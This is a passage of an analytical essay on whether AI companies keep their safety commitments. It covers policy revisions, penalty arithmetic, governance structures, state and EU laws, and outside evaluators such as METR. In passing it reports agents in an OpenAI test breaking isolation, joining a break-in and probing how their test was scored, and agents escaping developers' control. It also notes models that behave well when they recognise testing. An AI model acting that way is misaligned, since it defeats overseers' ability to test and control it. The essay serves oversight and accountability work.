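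A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That may be a real improvement, but a company that wanted only to pass would also stop at that score.

### Two readings of a changed promise

On a harsh reading, these promises were worthless, because the companies changed them as soon as they started to matter. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient." Without assuming anyone was dishonest, they argued that developers need investors and suppliers of computing power to fund enormous training runs, and that those backers will not put up for long with rules that reduce their returns.

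Gallagher adds that Anthropic kept its most demanding promises from becoming legally binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply and left the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it dropped its pledge to pause. A company that expected to keep its pledge might have been more willing to let a court enforce it, though lawyers at any company would advise against accepting extra liability voluntarily.

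The kinder reading is that the early rules were badly designed and that admitting this is better than quietly breaking them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, makes the best argument for it. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." If a bad result would force a company to stop while its rivals carried on, everyone involved would have a reason not to find one. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But a less drastic rule could lead to more honest tests, which may protect people better than a pause the company would always find a reason to avoid.

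Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, likewise see value in a company being honest about its constraints rather than retaining commitments it won't follow. They also worry that other developers will treat the change as an excuse.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company always said it might revise the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an employee who takes much of the responsibility for the change, makes this point but accepts that Anthropic had let people see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". One commenter quotes an earlier description of such commitments, which promised to delay AI "if needed", and argues that it would be odd to read this as meaning "unless other groups are not also delaying." The commenter is right about how most people would have understood the promise, and people act on what they understand. Employees may have joined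 Anthropic because of the pledge, and politicians may have trusted the company more. Anthropic kept those benefits when it dropped the pledge.

The two readings are partly compatible. The old rule may have been badly designed, and Anthropic may have noticed the flaws mainly because the rule was about to constrain it. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals pulled ahead, "has not yet arisen". So it changed the rule before it had to decide whether to pause. That is better than changing it during a crisis, but it means the public never found out whether Anthropic would have kept its word.

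### How to recognise an opportunistic revision

Timing is the easiest sign to check. If a company launches six big models a year at random times, a revision on a random date has about a 12% chance of falling in the eight days before one of them. The timing of the change to Anthropic's security standard was probably not a coincidence, though it could have been. Even an honest company reads its rules most carefully when it is about to apply them, so a revision just before a launch is suspicious but doesn't prove bad faith.

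The direction of a change matters more, because honest corrections to early rules should make some of them stricter. Anthropic did tighten parts of its policy by adding thresholds, starting to publish Risk Reports, and, in April 2026, giving its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews. But these changes mostly require the company to examine and explain its models, while the rules about when it must stop became weaker over the same period. Counting the changes in each direction would miss this difference.

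Advance notice gives outsiders a chance to object before a company acts. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect, but not earlier, and Anthropic released version 3.0 on the day it took effect. A company that wanted to show good faith could publish any loosened rule 60 days before it takes effect, or apply it only to models the company had not yet started to train. Either would make it much harder to loosen a rule so that a particular launch can go ahead.

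The most revealing fact about a revised safety rule is whether the company would have broken the old version had it stayed in force. If so, the revision let the company avoid a burden it had promised to accept; otherwise it gained the company little at the time. Outsiders usually can't tell which is true without the company's help, but the company could easily publish the answer with the new text. Anthropic did so in October 2024, when the failures were trivial.

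| Revision | Timing | Direction | Notice | Would the old rule have been broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluation interval, October 2024 | After a missed deadline | Looser | Published, with an admission | Yes, by three days |
| Anthropic's promise to define level 4 tests, March 2025 | Seven weeks before Opus 4 | Looser, with some new thresholds | Published, with reasons | Unclear |
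| OpenAI's clause about rivals, April 2025 | The day before o3 | Looser, with conditions | Published | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models, April 2025 | The day before o3 | Looser | Missing from the list of changes | Quite possibly |
| Anthropic's insider standard, May 2025 | Eight days before Opus 4 | Looser | Published, with reasons | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, February 2026 | Two weeks after a difficult judgement about a threshold | Looser on stopping, stricter on reporting | Published on the day it took effect | Not yet, by Anthropic's account |

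By these signs, OpenAI's change to its tests of fine-tuned models looks worst, because it came just before a launch, spared the company work it had reportedly been skipping, and was hard to notice. Anthropic described the change to its insider standard as minor, but it is more doubtful than that suggests. Anthropic made a much bigger change when it ended its pause pledge, but was far more open about it.

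A company's conduct after it drops a rule is also evidence of its good faith. Anthropic was holding back Mythos in the same months that it gave up its pledge, and that summer it paused some of its training although its policy no longer required it to. An opportunistic company would have been less likely to do either. But observers now have to predict Anthropic's next decision from its character and circumstances, because they no longer have the written commitment they could hold it to in 2023.

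## Which commitments would bind a company before a bad result arrives?

A commitment binds a company if the company can't break it or would lose more than it gained by doing so. Few promises by AI developers come close to meeting this standard. American state laws mostly enforce disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI have each set up a body to restrain the company, but both bodies can be bypassed. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, because officials can take a model off the market and fine its developer, but the fine may be too small.

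### Turning a pledge into a rule

Suppose Lark, the invented company, had published only this in January: "We will not release a model unless we are confident that it is safe." Lark could break that promise without anyone being able to show that it had. It can close the promise's loopholes one at a time.

1. Lark defines failure. A model fails if it completes 10 or more of 50 listed break-ins, with up to five attempts at each. An unfinished test also counts as a failure, so Lark can't pass by running out of time.
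2. It names the action. Lark will not sell a model that fails, or let staff outside the testing team use it. If it promised only to "respond appropriately", a meeting might be enough.
3. It sets a deadline. The hold starts within 24 hours of the result and lasts until hired attackers have tried for two weeks to get past the safeguards and failed. Otherwise Lark could go on investigating the result until after the launch.
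4. It gives the decision to people who don't profit from launching. Three outside reviewers, who receive a fixed fee and own no Lark shares, judge whether the model has met the conditions.
5. It accepts a penalty larger than the gain. Waiting would cost Lark $190 million, so if there is a 50% chance that the reviewers discover a breach, the penalty has to exceed $380 million. Lark deposits $400 million with a bank, which must give the money to charity if the reviewers find that Lark broke the rule.
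6. It makes the rule hard to loosen. Lark can tighten the rule at any time, but it needs the reviewers' consent to loosen it, and a looser version never applies to a model already in training.

The deposit is the kind of signal Spence's model describes. A company that means to keep its word gives up little by making the deposit because it expects to get the money back, while a company that plans to break its word expects to lose it. Hospitals deciding in January whether to believe Lark would learn far more from the deposit than from the original sentence.

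xAI's limit on dishonesty had an exact number and a clear action, but xAI itself decided that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause also named an action, but Anthropic could rewrite the pledge without anyone else's consent.

### How large a fine has to be

A hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, about as much as OpenAI, can launch a model now or spend six weeks improving the safeguards. Launching now would bring in 10% more revenue during those weeks, a gain of $50 billion × 10% × 6/52, or about $0.58 billion. If the law allows a fine of 3% of annual turnover, the company risks $1.5 billion. A company that cares only about money will wait if the expected fine exceeds the gain, which requires the chance of having to pay the fine to be above 0.58/1.5, or about 38%.

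That probability is hard to reach, because a regulator has to discover the breach and then win the case. If it discovers 60% of breaches and wins the full fine in half of those cases, the chance of a full fine is 30%, which is too low to stop the company from launching.

The table shows how high the chance of paying a 3% fine must be to deter an early launch.

| Extra revenue from launching early | Two weeks early | Six weeks early | Twelve weeks early |
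|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 19% | 38% |
| 10% | 13% | 38% | 77% |
| 20% | 26% | 77% | Even a certain fine is too small |

The company's size makes no difference, because the gain from launching early and the fine both grow with revenue. But a fine of this kind deters less when a model needs more work, because a longer delay gives up more revenue. If the model would add 10% to revenue, launching it more than about 16 weeks early earns more than the whole fine. Anthropic withheld Mythos for about four months, slightly longer than that.

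The calculation treats all the extra revenue as gain. If the company spends half of it on computing for customers, the threshold for six weeks falls from 38% to 19%. But the gain would be larger if early customers stayed for years. Growth also weakens a fine based on the previous year's turnover. If the company has tripled its revenue since then, 3% of last year's turnover is $0.5 billion, less than it gains by launching six weeks early.

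A court can make a fine a stronger deterrent by also taking back the company's gain. The company then risks paying about $2.08 billion to make $0.58 billion, so a 28% chance of paying is enough to deter it. California is asking for something similar in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky.

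The ordinary penalties in that case are tiny by comparison. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major developer has found.

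### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

A fine comes after the launch, but a company can also give somebody the power to refuse a launch beforehand. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to provide that check. The trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, and the trust's special share gives it no claim on profits, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. This arrangement satisfies the fourth of Lark's steps better than most companies' boards do.

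But the trustees don't decide on launches. They can replace directors, and the directors could overrule or dismiss Dario Amodei. Under Anthropic's policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and then inform the board. Trustees who objected to a launch would have to hear about it in time, win over or replace several directors, and get them to act, perhaps within days. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, doubts that the trust will be a key check now that Anthropic is public. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports what he told The Verge, along with a former employee's view that the trust has no meaningful power.

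Financial Express reports that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. They effectively choose the other three directors. They can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders approves. If Founder LLC's own votes count towards that majority, the founders can supply it themselves. The unanimity requirement still protects the trust, since any one founder could block its dissolution.

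Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise its control rights. The founders would have a strong motive, because each one's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing. If a delay cut the share price by 1%, each would lose $200 million on paper. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so each one's eventual personal loss would be nearer $40 million.

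Anthropic argues in its filing that founder control shields its mission from market pressure. It describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests. Outside shareholders can't vote the founders out over a delay or a reckless launch, so the arrangement protects whichever decision the founders prefer. Ann Lipton of the University of Colorado Law School told The Verge that people either have faith in the founders and the trust to balance society's interests or they don't. She thought the real constraint would be Anthropic's need for money.

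Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance public and private interests. This duty lets them accept a costly delay but doesn't require one, and under Delaware law, the people a bad launch might harm can't sue to enforce it. There is also little precedent, because the few listed companies of this type are much smaller, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

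### OpenAI's foundation and its committee

A formal power can fail in practice, as it did for OpenAI's board in November 2023. The directors, who had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without the people who objected. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. But Tallarita's alliance of founders and employees would look rather similar to the group that brought Altman back.

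OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 on terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's usual standards. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider the company's mission and disregard shareholders' profits.

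On paper, OpenAI's committee has direct power over a launch, which Anthropic's trustees lack. But the committee is less independent, because it answers to the foundation. When the new structure began, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the business, so its charitable budget depends on OpenAI's success. Anthropic's trust has no stake in the company's profits.

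Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation more important than OpenAI's foundation. That is doubtful, because OpenAI Group is also a public benefit corporation, and the OpenAI committee's power to stop a release is more specific than a general duty to balance interests. But there is no well-known case of the committee stopping a release against executives' wishes. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, and it isn't clear what part the committee played.

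Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, said he saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. His appointment suggests that OpenAI was willing to hear bad news, though he would need a majority of the board to act on it.

### Laws that can reach a launch

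California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. These duties make a bad result harder to hide, but they don't prohibit a developer from launching a model with a bad result unless its own framework does.

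The framework is also easy to change. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Lark could loosen its rule, launch the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. Gallagher pointed out that Anthropic kept its more demanding policy separate from the document it published to comply with the law.

A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The company in the penalty example would gain about $577 million by launching six weeks early, so a court would have to find 577 violations, each deserving the full penalty, to offset the gain. California's failed SB 1047 would have come closer to offsetting it, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost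 for a first violation and 30% for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). For a model that took $5 billion of computing to train (an invented figure), the maximum penalties would be $500 million and $1.5 billion.

New York's law is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can bring such a case. An earlier text, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law doesn't include this direct limit on launch decisions.

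New York law forbids a large developer to deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, owners, offices and contacts, and has nothing to do with test results. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day, or $42,000 over six weeks. The company in the example would be gaining almost $14 million a day.

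Illinois has its own law, SB 315. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists Illinois, California and New York among the states whose safeguards Democrats in Congress want to protect. Congress could override any of these laws with a weaker national standard.

The EU's AI Act affects a launch more directly. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can fine a developer that refuses, or otherwise breaks the rules, up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The worked example uses a fine of this size, and the same weaknesses apply here. The Commission usually acts after a launch, and a developer that withdraws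 a model in Europe can still sell it in the United States.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not legally binding. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would face no fine. It might still have some effect if an auditor found a breach and made it public.

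| Rule | What could stop a launch | Largest penalty | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer's own framework, or an unfiled disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Disclosure |
| EU AI Act | A restriction or withdrawal in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover | Disclosure and sale |
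| White House accord | Nothing enforceable | None | Voluntary internal controls |

American officials can sometimes stop a model without a law written for the purpose. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. That was far more severe than any penalty under SB 53. But an improvised power is a poor substitute for a commitment, because neither the company nor the public can know in advance which results will trigger it.

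### Asking for a law

If a company asks for a law that would have stopped it from doing something it wanted to do, that is good evidence that it wants to be bound. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico reported on 16 October 2026, does poorly by that standard. A judge could halt a model only if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion, were imminent. CNA reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask the judge for a halt, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi points out that even the Hugging Face break-in would not have met the threshold.

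Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had taken the threshold from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He said the draft was an early translation of the company's ideas, shared with a small number of congressional offices, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Under the draft, a court could halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, and developers would have to report when a model broke out of containment and reached outside systems. thezvi called the power over internal use a big improvement.

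Under the proposal, developers could choose and pay the evaluators who would warn the government, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. A company could still hire an evaluator it expected to be lenient, and Cimino said Anthropic was still working out how to prevent this. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

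In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using fear in its lobbying to get rules that would suit its own business. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company trying to crush small rivals would hardly exempt them, so in this respect the bill doesn't fit the accusation well. It fits better with a company that wants one predictable national rule instead of several state ones, which is a respectable aim but involves little sacrifice.

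Anthropic's earlier lobbying is more impressive. In 2025 it angered White House officials by urging Congress to reject a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). That risked something the company valued while its competitors were courting the administration. The signal would have been stronger if Anthropic hadn't proposed overriding some of the same kinds of state rules a year later.

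OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Later that month, Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent approval, and invited Altman to join the request if his calls for caution were genuine. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The reply was reasonable, because no company's lawyers would welcome such a sweeping order, which also covered ChatGPT's use by children. But it shows that OpenAI was asking only for rules that would also bind its competitors. Such rules would leave its competitive position much as it was, whereas a rule for OpenAI alone could lose it customers. An opportunistic company might well support industry-wide rules, but it would never volunteer to be bound alone.

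Either company could give stronger evidence of good faith by binding itself without waiting for Congress. It could write its strictest promises into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, or deposit money as Lark did.

### When the rule is wrong

One objection to binding commitments is that nobody knows enough to write them. A test result that seemed alarming in January may look trivial by June. Lark's rule could also do harm by keeping customers on a worse model. If the old model deceives users and the new one doesn't, but the new one fails the break-in test, the rule keeps customers on the deceptive model for another six weeks.

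Rigid rules can also discourage honest testing, as Karnofsky argued about Anthropic's old policy. Lark's rule counts every unfinished test as a failure, so the company can't avoid a bad result by leaving a test unfinished, but it could still do so by choosing weak prompts or poor tools.

These objections are stronger against fixed numbers than against fixed procedures. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That figure will probably become outdated, so the law requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. Developers can comment, but they can't change the definition themselves just before a launch. Lark's sixth step works the same way. If the break-in test becomes meaningless, Lark can take the evidence to its reviewers and ask for a better test.

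Lark would also need an exception for emergencies, such as replacing a dangerous model with a less dangerous one. The reviewers, who have no money at stake, could grant it, publish their reasons and limit it to 30 days.

The rule also costs Lark money when its test wrongly fails a safe model. Suppose this happens to one safe model in ten. At $190 million per needless delay, the rule costs Lark an average of $19 million for every safe model it launches. That gives Lark a good reason to pay for a more accurate test, and the reviewers can check that the new test catches dangerous models at least as often as the old one.

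The same caution applies to a pass. Models may behave well because they recognise that they are being tested, and a rule written before anyone knew this could let a dangerous model through. Lark should treat its 50 break-ins as a minimum and let the reviewers hold a model back for a danger nobody had thought of in January.

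## Can outsiders see whether a company acted on a bad result?

Outsiders can seldom see whether a company acted on a bad result unless the company lets them. If a developer gets a bad result, tells nobody and launches anyway, the public record looks the same as if the model had passed. In 2026 several developers gave outside evaluators much better access to internal data, and one evaluator found that Anthropic's public report had understated how fast its research was accelerating. But developers still choose who gets access and can withhold much of the evidence from the public.

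### What a clean record is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI company has a 40% chance of getting a bad test result in a given year. A committed company always publishes a bad result, while an opportunistic one hides it 90% of the time. The committed company then publishes no bad result in 60% of years, and the opportunistic one in 96%. An observer who starts with a 50% probability that a company is committed should lower it to 38% after a year with no published bad result, and raise it to 91% if the company publishes one.

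People tend to react the other way round, criticising the company that admits a failure and leaving the clean one alone, which gives every company a reason to hide bad results. Better detection would help honest companies too. If outsiders uncovered 80% of hidden results, the opportunistic company would have a clean record in only 67% of years, and the probability of commitment after a clean year would fall only to 47%.

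To tell whether a company acted on a bad result, an outsider has to know the standard, the score, what the company had planned before it saw the score, and what it did afterwards. Evaluators usually see the score but have rarely seen the plans.

### Evaluators who need an invitation

Anyone can test a model that has been released, and METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. By then, though, the developer has already decided to release the model. An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model depends on the developer for access, time and often permission to publish.

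Outsiders used to have poor access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early assessment of GPT-4, which warned that evaluators would need to test the final version and train it further before they could reliably judge its dangerous abilities. At the time, METR had only informal arrangements with developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. METR could test internal models and read their chain of thought, the notes a model writes while it works on a problem. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

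More access doesn't help testers much without time to use it, and some now get only days. That makes it harder to follow up strange results, which is often how testers find something the developer has missed.

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR can therefore survive financially without any one developer, but any developer can stop inviting it to do assessments.

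METR has sometimes been willing to criticize a company it works with. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review, an updated review and an account of the differences between them. Anthropic continued to work with METR afterwards. This is encouraging, but outsiders can't know how many criticisms evaluators have softened or withheld.

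### Scores with and without safeguards

A model can score well on a safety test because it lacks dangerous knowledge or because it has that knowledge but refuses to share it. Only the second kind of model becomes dangerous if someone gets past its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, therefore argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should test and report both what a model can do before they add safeguards and how well it refuses afterwards.

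Researchers found that most developers reported either what a model could do with few refusals or how it performed with safeguards, but not both. OpenAI published both for its model o1. Anthropic reported what Claude could do with few refusals but not how well the finished model refused, and Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

The researchers showed the value of having both kinds of result with a small experiment on four models. They used chemistry questions that were close to dangerous subjects but harmless enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote them as requests that somebody making a chemical weapon might send. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the first result would have thought the two models equally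 worrying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered fewer of the harmless questions correctly (55% and 45%) and also complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests.

The experiment illustrates the argument but doesn't measure the real danger. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the innocent questions as a substitute, and they chose their pass marks arbitrarily. A company could also weaken both scores by testing carelessly. Still, a company that has to publish both scores can't use good refusals to hide a dangerous ability, and outsiders can judge how much the model's safety depends on its safeguards. The researchers also want government institutes to test models before safeguards are added, which would let someone else check the first score.

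### A proposal for auditing AI companies

Most of this testing examines the model, and a model test can't show how a company responds to a bad result in its meetings, emails and launch schedules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors examine these as well. Auditors would check a company's claims against non-public evidence and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at how the company makes safety decisions and uses models internally, as well as the products it sells.

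The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. Auditors would take less for granted at level 3 and less still at level 4, the only level at which they could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

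Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers, but concede that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So even if every leading company adopted their near-term proposal, an audit could not rule out competent and determined deception. It could make such deception harder, because the company would have to keep its documents, staff's answers and computing records consistent with each other.

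They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would inspect the auditors, much as an American board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. An audit would expire when its assumptions stopped being true, for example after a new release or a serious incident. Expiry matters for AI because a finding about last month's model may be of little use in judging this month's.

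### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that an auditor's incentives affect the result comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and they used to choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years, randomly assigning 233 of 473 factories to it.

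In those 233 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. A second team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut it most.

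Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones can't explain the result. But the researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed.

AI developers could copy much of this. They could pay into a common fund, let an independent body choose the evaluator, and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator themselves, and the repeated tests could expose one. METR already takes no fee, so the important change for METR would be guaranteed access that a developer could not withdraw after a harsh report.

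Other parts of the Gujarat example apply less well to AI. Gujarat had a fixed legal limit for smoke and many auditors who could measure it. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model properly, and they may disagree about what its score means. The factories also had to fear a regulator, while an AI company may have only bad publicity to fear if a voluntary audit finds a breach.

### What METR saw at OpenAI and Anthropic

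METR studied OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face and published its findings on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised board. About 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that METR did not share its prompts or code, but that a careful reader could interpret the published evidence about as well as she could. But the review was a brief study of the agents' behaviour, so it gives more evidence about what they did than about which managers had known of the danger.

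METR's next investigation was longer. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases because it was too sensitive.

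METR's main measure was a capability index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but was very unsure of this.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its threshold for automated research, which it could pass if AI doubles the speed of its research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems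 plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the doubt that an outsider needed to know about to see how close the company was to its threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR publicly said the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

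In this rare case, an outsider saw a company's private judgement about a threshold and could compare it with the public one. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR in and letting the criticism appear two weeks before its stock market listing. The credit is limited because research that is speeding up may please investors, even though it worries safety experts.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important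 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they don't help a reader judge whether a particular redaction was necessary or just convenient for Anthropic. METR admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

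For this reason, Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and notice if an evaluator was too friendly to a company. She also doubts that there is much to audit yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove, so an evaluator couldn't report a breach.

### Embedded evaluators

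Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed only the White House accord, which doesn't require that much access.

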